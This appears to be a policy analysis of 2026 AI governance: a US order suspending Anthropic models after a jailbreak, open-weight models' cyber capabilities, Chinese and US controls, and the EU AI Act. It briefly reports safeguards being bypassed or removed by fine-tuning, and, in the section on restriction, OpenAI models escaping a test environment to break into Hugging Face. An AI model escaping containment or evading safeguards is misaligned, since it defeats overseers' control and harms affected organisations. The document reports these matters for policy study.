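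The government can still argue that access amounts to a release because of distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read. It excludes object code, the form that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If sharing object code isn't a release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with Fable 5 a release.

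BIS's own record also counts against the order. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law fell short. The bill is weaker evidence, since legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that already exists.

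The critics' reading of the rules seems better, but no court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. It dropped the case once access returned.

### Eighteen days of controls

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list had more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*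 (2026).

The model with fewer safeguards came back first because the government knew who would be using it. The exception also removed the problem that had forced the shutdown, because Anthropic now had to check only which organisation an account belonged to, which is far easier than checking each user's nationality.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick could still reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

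Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also stops harmless coding requests more often, and Fable 5 passes those to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards. By 2 September, Lutnick was saying "We trust Anthropic", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

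| Who lost access on 12 June | When the government allowed it again |
|---|---|
| Users of Fable 5 in any country | 30 June (service resumed on 1 July) |
| Listed US institutions using Mythos 5 | 26 June |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | 26 June for Mythos 5, 30 June for Fable 5 |
| Other Mythos 5 users, including those abroad | 30 June |

### What users turned to

Most customers probably switched to another Anthropic model. 9to5Mac reported that new sessions ran on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, while open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software had to change that software, though few could have depended heavily on the model after three days.

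On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, to subscribers to its coding plan, and the weights followed on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). In its published description of the model, Z.ai promised "technical access without borders". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) presents the release as the market's reply to the order. But Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, which could have influenced the timing and the slogan at most. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday.

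Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, shows some sign of users switching away from Anthropic. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week it released Fable 5 to 17.6% two weeks later, while GLM-5.2's share rose from zero to 6.7%. But about half of Anthropic's loss reversed the rise that Fable 5 had brought, and GLM-5.2, as a good new open-weight model, would have attracted users anyway. OpenRouter's customers also find it unusually easy to switch, so these figures probably overstate how many users left Anthropic altogether.

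The order's larger effect may be on governments and firms that were choosing a supplier. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that those who control infrastructure can unplug it. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its new model as free from the risk of export controls. The next such order would not reach a customer who had moved to an open-weight model for this reason.

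### Did the order reduce the danger?

The order stopped all use of the two models, so its value depends on what an attacker could have used instead. Almost any alternative would have worked for the technique Amazon found, so if that technique was the only danger, the order prevented almost nothing. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic offered its customers as a replacement, found the same vulnerabilities in the company's tests.

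The order looks more useful if officials feared a worse jailbreak that would unlock all of Mythos 5's capabilities. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so an attacker who lost access to it would have had no equal substitute. Testers had not found such a jailbreak, although Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. The government published no evidence that anyone was close to finding one.

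A government that believes an attack is imminent can't spend months consulting the public, and explaining a jailbreak in detail would help people copy it. The order was also easy to reverse, which Collingridge would have seen as an advantage. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis accepts that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern and rejects the idea that the US government aimed it at Europe.

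Even so, the way the department acted is hard to defend. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before release. The two sides were already in court because the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the order was connected to this dispute, but officials announced no general standard that would have shown they were treating Anthropic like its competitors. War on the Rocks argues that even sound evidence needs a structured process, and that officials had no trusted way to assess competing claims from different companies.

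The settlement did not fill that gap. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the June letter sets no criteria for reimposing controls and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The law firm represented Legion, but the letter does lack these terms. Ten days before the order, the president had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. By 26 June, OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at the government's request. A developer might reasonably conclude that the voluntary system was compulsory in practice, and perhaps that it should be careful about what it tells officials.

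A narrower order might have provided much of the same protection. The department could have told Anthropic to block the disputed kinds of cybersecurity request, or to limit Fable 5 for a few days to organisations it could identify, as it later did with Mythos 5. Blocking only those requests, which is roughly what the new classifier did, could have let hundreds of millions of people with no interest in hacking keep the model. But Anthropic took about two weeks to build and test that classifier, so officials who thought the threat was urgent would still have needed a cruder block in the meantime.

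## Open-weight models: what can be restricted once the files are public

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in one evening because its customers never held the weights. Four days later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, so nobody can switch that model off. Governments can still slow the companies that will build the next open-weight model and pressure businesses that use or host the current ones, but they can do very little about a copy on someone's own hardware.

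### What a developer gives up

A developer that hosts its own model can see how customers use it. It can screen requests, ban a customer who is breaking into networks, and repair a safeguard when someone finds a way around it, as Anthropic did after Amazon's researchers got past one in Fable 5. If these measures fail, the developer can withdraw the model. Publishing the weights ends these powers over every copy that other people run. The developer can still ban someone from its own hosted version, but that person can download the model and keep using it.

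Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and because the effects of that training are stored in the weights, a downloaded copy initially refuses them too. But anyone with the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May 2026 showing that people can remove safeguards this way quickly and easily. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that current rules are not equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can bypass.

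Attackers may not even need to remove a model's safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping an agent develop exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but that helps only while someone else hosts it, because people who run the model themselves can get around the safeguards.

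Many legitimate users want this independence from the developer. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and no provider can change the model or discontinue it.

### A lead of four to seven months

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' ability to carry out cyberattacks since 2023, and hosted models have consistently outperformed open-weight ones. This lead gives defenders time to prepare before open-weight models gain the same capabilities. A software company can use the best hosted model to find and fix flaws in its products before attackers have an unmonitored model that can find them.

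In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

The researchers used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI graded the tasks by how much experience a person would need. A technical person with little security knowledge could typically solve 18 tasks, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 needed three to ten years' experience, and 8 needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

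GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network intrusion that Mythos Preview completed in the spring. A model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and has to work through it alone. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hosted models for this work.

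The open-weight models were much cheaper to run at their developers' advertised prices.

| Models compared | Cost per short task | Cost per network run |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | $6.12 and $15.17 | $46 and $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 | $0.28 and $12.50 | $1.19 and $85 |

The task costs cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. For the price of one network run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could pay for about 70 with V4-Pro. Each V4-Pro run would usually get less far, but running many can partly make up for that if failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker.

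AISI notes several limitations of these results. The researchers did little to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so they probably underestimated those models slightly. The simulated network has no defenders or security software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks, partly because it has only a few such networks. The scores also don't show whether a model stalled because it could not perform a step or because it lost track of a long plan. All the tests concern cyberattacks, so the lead in biology, for example, could be quite different.

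AISI measured the lead by finding the older hosted model that each open-weight model most resembled, so the figure describes how long ago hosted models reached the level GLM-5.2 has now reached. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. If the lead stayed the same, open-weight models would catch up with them between August and November, but AISI warns that its results do not predict whether they will.

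### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI then tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable hosted models completed it in six and seven. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to.

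They also used ExploitBench, which scores models on how far they get in turning known flaws into working attacks. Its 41 flaws are in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none.

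The agencies switched off the American models' safeguards to measure everything the models could do, but ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. An attacker therefore has to choose between a stronger model that may refuse and a weaker one that will probably comply, so the practical gap between them is likely to be smaller than the gap in their scores.

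These results came out four days before the deadline for releasing the weights, when Moonshot could still have kept the weights private. The British and US governments had no authority to make it do so, but the Chinese government did. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that Chinese officials did not consider the open distribution of Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Moonshot later published the weights.

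### Why American export law stops at publication

The previous case depended on whether access to a hosted model counts as an export. With open-weight models, the American government faces an earlier obstacle, the published exclusion, under which export controls do not cover most technology and software already made public without restrictions on passing it on. For example, an engineer in Boston may need a licence to email an unpublished design for an advanced chip to a colleague in Shanghai. She generally doesn't need one if the design is already on a public website, because the colleague could download it himself.

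The Biden administration applied the same principle when it first controlled model weights. Its Framework for AI Diffusion, issued in January 2025, created a category, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The category excluded every model whose weights were public. It also excluded closed models less capable than the best open-weight one, so each stronger open release would have shrunk the set of controlled models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, just before companies had to comply with most of it.

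The exclusion for published weights is reasonable, because a licence requirement for a file that anyone can download mostly burdens people who obey the law. But it also gave developers an odd incentive to publish. Under 4E091, an American developer might have needed a licence to send its weights privately to one trusted customer in India, yet it could have avoided the control by publishing them to everyone.

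Congress or the Commerce Department could narrow the exclusion for future models. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would probably be porous, and that governments should instead use each model's risks to decide how its developer should release it. A narrower exclusion would also raise the constitutional question of whether weights are protected speech, and it would mainly bind American developers, who publish few of the leading open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that most of the capable open-weight models in September 2026 were Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. A company that trains and publishes a model in China doesn't normally need the US government's permission.

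Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. For Chinese models, these chokepoints are mostly things a company needs before it has a model to publish.

### Slowing the next model

American suppliers need a licence to send controlled goods, software or technology to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. In June 2026, the White House held off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, even though a panel of officials had approved listing them, according to *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems* (Stan, 2026). Officials took a harder line after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, accused Moonshot of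 distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology, which could slow its next model. But it would not stop a firm in Ohio from downloading Kimi K3, because the firm sends nothing to Moonshot by downloading it.

Sanctions could restrict a little more, since they can bar Americans from any dealings with a company. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence requires some businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. If sanctions made that agreement illegal, an American business that needed one would have to stop selling access or break the licence. A company that runs Kimi K3 only for its own staff needs no agreement, so it could continue much as before.

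Stopping distillation may also do little to slow Chinese models. Uren notes that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance, and that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks people overstate distillation's importance.

Chips are a more promising target, because training a large model takes enormous computing power. American law already restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. For example, a data centre in Norway could rent many of its American chips to DeepSeek without the chips ever entering China. In November BIS (2026), the export control bureau, released a rule to close this route. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence for chips that go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China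 or other countries under an American arms embargo.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a second part of the rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS considered these countries likely places for buyers to divert chips to China. The rule exempts qualifying American companies operating there, but their suppliers must report the transactions.

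The rule does not affect models that people have already downloaded, and it could encourage open releases. Webster points out that companies short of chips struggle to serve their users while also training the next model. Publishing the weights helps because users then supply their own hardware. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, likewise say Beijing supports open weights partly to offset its shortage of computing power. A Chinese company with less access to chips might therefore finish fewer models but have more reason to publish each one.

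### China's own controls

The Chinese government is the only one that can directly stop its companies from publishing weights. In a speech at an AI conference in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping said countries should encourage open source, but he also called for security and for measures against loss of control. Webster takes this to mean that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these goals.

Open models have brought China users, goodwill and customers for its cloud companies. Chinese officials also seem to have less to fear from these models at home than outsiders often suppose, because anyone who used one to organise dissent would still have to reach people through Chinese platforms, which verify their users' identities and monitor them. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason for a crackdown on open models.

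During the summer, China's commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. The options included a ban on public release. By August, Cheung and Wang saw Beijing moving towards a tiered system in which companies could freely publish models with basic capabilities, officials would review the most advanced models before release, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China.

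On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS called the draft a potential shift in China's long support for open-weight models. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict exports of the other 26.

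Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gives two examples of prohibited exports: the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data, and the core technology of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or central government work. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), China's draft would also prohibit exporting AI technology that generates malicious code and restrict exporting technology that finds vulnerabilities.

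The draft's effect depends on how officials treat general-purpose models. Kimi K3 can look for software flaws, but so can any model that is good at programming. If that ability alone is enough to restrict a model, nearly every leading open-weight release would need approval. If the draft covers only specialised hacking tools, Moonshot and Z.ai could carry on much as they do now. The commerce ministry has promised simpler licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that it expects releases to continue in some form.

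Like American law, the Chinese draft does not restrict material that is already public. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft excludes technology published through open-source releases or academic papers. It also excludes access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so a foreign customer could still use a hosted Chinese model. The June order against Anthropic, by contrast, targeted foreign customers' access.

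### Have Chinese releases slowed?

By late October there was little sign of it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights within weeks of Bessent's threat, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights were public six days after China issued its draft. Consultation on the draft ran until 15 November, so in late October the only immediate duty was to register certain transfers abroad.

The November chip rule could still delay releases, because a developer that loses the chips it rents abroad would probably take longer to train each model. But suppliers can apply for licences, and it is too early to see any effect on releases.

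How much time defenders have to prepare also depends on whichever company publishes first. If Moonshot needs an extra six months but DeepSeek releases an equally good model on schedule, defenders gain no time. The November rule has an advantage here over adding one company to the Entity List, because it covers every Chinese developer that rents chips abroad, though some will depend on rented chips more than others.

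People draw opposite lessons from the older chip controls. An article in Lawfare calls them a cautionary tale because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of escalating restrictions. AISI's figures also show a narrowing lead. AsiaOne's report credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead. Both could be right, since the gap might have narrowed faster if China had been able to buy the chips freely. The narrowing alone is therefore weak evidence that the controls failed.

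### Restricting the use of existing copies

The clearest adopted measure is a procurement ban. On 24 July, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their computer systems. It used a 2018 law that lets the government exclude risky suppliers. The public learned of the order only in October, according to *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026).

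The department's main stated concern was that DeepSeek collects a lot of user data, which Chinese security laws could compel it to hand over. That is a strong argument against using DeepSeek's app, but a weaker one against an agency running the open weights on its own isolated servers, where the data stays. The department's other concern, that the models might contain hidden malware or security flaws, would also apply to a downloaded copy.

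The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). This could affect many suppliers, but agencies may struggle to apply it. A software company can take DeepSeek's weights, train them further and sell the result under its own name, and the buyer may never learn where the model came from. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not apply to national security systems. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) adds that the order does not bind private businesses or individuals.

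A procurement ban works because the government controls its own purchases, just as Beijing could keep OpenClaw off official computers. The ban can protect agencies' data, but it doesn't stop someone from using DeepSeek to attack an agency from outside.

American officials reportedly considered a much broader step in July: banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The ban would legally apply to every copy those companies had already downloaded. A bank would delete its copy because it has lawyers and regulators to answer to, but a criminal would keep his, so the ban would mostly stop people who were unlikely to misuse the models. It would make more sense as a way to protect American developers' revenue or to keep possible hidden flaws out of important companies.

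Rules for hosting companies could affect harmful users more directly, because the largest open-weight models are hard to run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a normal computer has. Webster notes that running the most capable models at full capacity can require hardware worth millions of dollars. Most people who want to use Kimi K3 will therefore pay a company to run it.

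A company that hosts an open-weight model has much of the control that the original developer gave up. It can screen requests, ban customers, or stop offering the model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on models, argues that firms providing access to a model are often the best positioned to act. A liability rule could make American hosts pay for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented, which would give them a reason to look for misuse.

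The rule would work less well for companies that only store weights for download, since they never see how people use the model afterwards. They could take a file down, but other copies would remain. Cloud companies that rent out bare machines would also find the rule hard to apply, because a customer can install the model privately and the company may see only that the machine is in use.

Liability for hosts prevents less harm if blocked users can move to hosts abroad, as a made-up example shows. Suppose people attempt 1,000 harmful uses of a large open-weight model in a year, and 60% go through American hosts. If liability leads those hosts to stop half of these, they block 300. If two thirds of the blocked uses then move to hosts in other countries, the rule prevents 100. That may still be worthwhile, especially if hosts can screen cheaply. But smaller open-weight models keep improving,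 and a user who can run a good enough model on a laptop doesn't need a host.

### The case against restriction

Hosts that fear liability might also turn away people who investigate attacks, because an investigator's requests can look much like an attacker's. This problem arose in practice in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

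Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with leading hosted models. This required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards hindered the work because the providers could not tell whether the requests came from a victim or an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. The model analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the timeline and identified which credentials the intruders had touched. Hugging Face estimated that this took hours rather than the usual days. Running the model locally also let the company avoid sending its sensitive data to anyone else.

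This is good evidence that open-weight models help defenders, though it comes from a single incident and from a company whose business depends on open models. Developers of hosted models could meet some of this need by giving verified security teams versions with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do for leading security firms and researchers. A small company under attack might not have that access, but it can download GLM-5.2 right away if it has or can rent suitable machines.

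GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it would work with attack code, which also makes it useful to attackers. Uren opposes an outright American ban on foreign open-weight models but expects them to soon be capable of intrusions like the one Hugging Face suffered.

Much of the technology industry took the same side. CEPA reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell, IBM, Hugging Face and more than 20 other companies signed a letter rejecting a ban on open weights, and that OpenAI joined days later. Many of these firms sell chips, computers or cloud services to people who run open models, so they had commercial reasons to sign.

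Anthropic sells access to hosted models that compete with free open-weight ones, so restrictions on open-weight models would serve its commercial interests. Yet in *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build a more powerful model than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent that, because such a government could use its best model without publishing it.

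Opponents of a ban also argue that it would leave the market in the rest of the world to Chinese developers. According to Lawfare's article, Chinese open-weight models accounted for roughly 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter in 2026, up from under 2% of traffic in late 2024. Their share elsewhere is probably lower because OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, but they are clearly gaining ground. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. This could attract users who would otherwise choose a Chinese model for its price or convenience. It would do less to stop attackers, who can pick whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

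These arguments are much stronger against banning models outright than against requiring safety work before publication. Tech Policy Press published a piece that opposes a ban but supports requiring developers of open models, like developers of closed ones, to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. This duty would apply while the developer can still delay the release or keep the weights private. The US government could impose it on American companies, but covering most of the leading open-weight models would require China to impose a similar duty. The two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI only in September 2026.

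## The EU AI Act and freely published agent software

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and limit serious risks, starting before release, whether they publish the weights or keep them private. It places much lighter requirements on people who publish agent frameworks and other free tools, and puts most duties on the companies that turn those tools into products. Regulators therefore have considerable power over companies with customers in Europe, but very little over anyone else who has a copy.

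### One recruitment agent

Suppose a volunteer in Lisbon publishes an agent framework on GitHub. A company in Munich combines it with an open-weight model from a Chinese developer and sells the result as a recruitment agent that reads applications, ranks candidates and arranges interviews. A supermarket chain in Lyon uses the agent to hire staff.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. The Munich company is therefore the provider of the recruitment agent, the Chinese developer is the provider of the model, and the supermarket is a deployer.

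The volunteer is probably neither. Under the act, software reaches the market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", and hobby projects normally aren't supplied that way. A framework without a model may not even be an AI system.

| Party | Role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | Usually none | Usually none |
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Copyright policy and a summary of training data, with many more duties if the model poses systemic risk |
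| Munich company | Provider of a high-risk system | Risk management, testing, documentation, human oversight, registration, incident reports |
| Supermarket | Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the agent, suspend it if it endangers people or their rights |

The Munich company has the most to do because recruitment is on the act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III). Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the act does not require a regulator's approval before sale, so the company will mostly check its own compliance. If the agent only arranged interviews, the company could argue that the agent posed no significant risk, though it would have to document that assessment and register the agent. Ranking candidates by their personal characteristics is profiling, which rules out that argument.

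The supermarket could also download the framework and a model and build the same agent itself. It would then be the provider as well as the deployer and take on the Munich company's duties, because the act covers systems that an organisation puts into service for its own use. An employer that thinks it has merely installed free software could easily miss this.

### Three open-source exemptions

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists several exemptions for free software in the act. The broadest is Article 2(12), under which the act "does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences", according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. The exemption does not cover systems that are high-risk, that fall under the act's bans, or that fall under Article 50, which sets transparency rules for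 systems that interact directly with people or generate content.

Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exemption surprisingly limited, which seems right for agents, since many of them exchange messages with people. OpenClaw would probably fall under Article 50 if its release counted as commercial. That partly answers the question the Dutch data protection authority raised when it warned against the software. But the duty would be small, mainly to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, and it would not require the maintainers to turn on the sandbox.

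Making money from the software also ends the exemption. *Recital 103*, part of the act's explanatory preamble, excludes components "provided against a price or otherwise monetised", including through paid technical support. Posting code on an open repository does not count as monetisation. The volunteer in Lisbon can therefore share the framework freely, but could lose the exemption by selling support contracts to large firms.

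Article 25(4) requires a company that makes a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its parts, setting out the information and technical help the company needs to comply. The rule exempts people who publish "tools, services, processes, or components, other than general-purpose AI models" under a free licence, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act. The volunteer therefore owes the Munich company no information or help under this rule, and the company must work out for itself how the framework behaves.

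The Chinese developer gets no such exemption, because it supplies a general-purpose model. It formally needs a written agreement with the Munich company, and the 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule, but it may never learn that the company downloaded the weights. A licence and good public documentation might satisfy the rule, but that is untested.

The third exemption, Article 53(2), covers general-purpose models "released under a free and open-source licence" whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. According to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, the exemption lifts only some duties. The developer doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Kimi K3 might not qualify,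 since its licence requires some businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the abandoned American control on model weights. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

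A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, 24 developers had signed it by mid-2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta had refused. Signatories must examine four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If they find a risk unacceptable, they must restrict the model or withhold it. This is probably the most useful rule in the system for open-weight models, because it applies while the developer still has the only copy.

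### When the duties start

Most of the duties in the recruitment example do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Parliament and the Council approved the delay in June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for recruitment and the other uses in Annex III.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
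|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency and the Commission's enforcement powers over models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices |

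The amendment delays nearly every obligation that matters for the recruitment agent, including the supermarket's duties as a deployer. It is not a broad pause for model developers, however, and National Law Review warns organisations not to treat it as one.

Some systems will avoid the high-risk duties for longer. If the Munich company lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to private employers after December without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

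Nobody knows yet whether replacing an agent's underlying model with a newer one counts as a significant change. If it does, most agents will lose their exemption from the rules within months, because companies replace models often. If it doesn't, an agent could change a great deal and still be exempt.

### Powers over products and models

Once the high-risk duties apply, national market surveillance authorities will enforce them against the Munich company. These authorities already police the safety of products such as toys and electrical goods. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, an authority can demand documents and datasets, inspect premises without notice, obtain samples to take apart and, under some conditions, see source code. It can then fine the company and order it to fix, withdraw or recall the agent. It can also ask online services to cut off access.

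If the agent turned out to reject older applicants, the German authority could therefore stop its sale and have the supermarket's copy taken out of service. These powers are strong, and the framework's free availability hardly weakens them, because the company has an address, a bank account and a customer list.

The model has a different regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. It also supervises most agents whose developer made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT Agent. A company that builds on someone else's model usually answers to a national authority, so a fault in the Munich agent could involve two regulators, each seeing only part of it.

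Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act let the European Commission demand documents from a model's provider and test the model. Article 93 lets it ask the provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, but there appears to be no public case yet of it using them to restrict or recall a model. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so the absence of cases is weak evidence of how willing it is to act.

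Staffing is a better reason for doubt. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, spread across six units, some of which promote AI rather than regulate it. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit alone. Gardhouse and colleagues estimated the office's base pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute. They also found no clear plan for getting the computing power that testing requires.

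### What a recall of copied weights could mean

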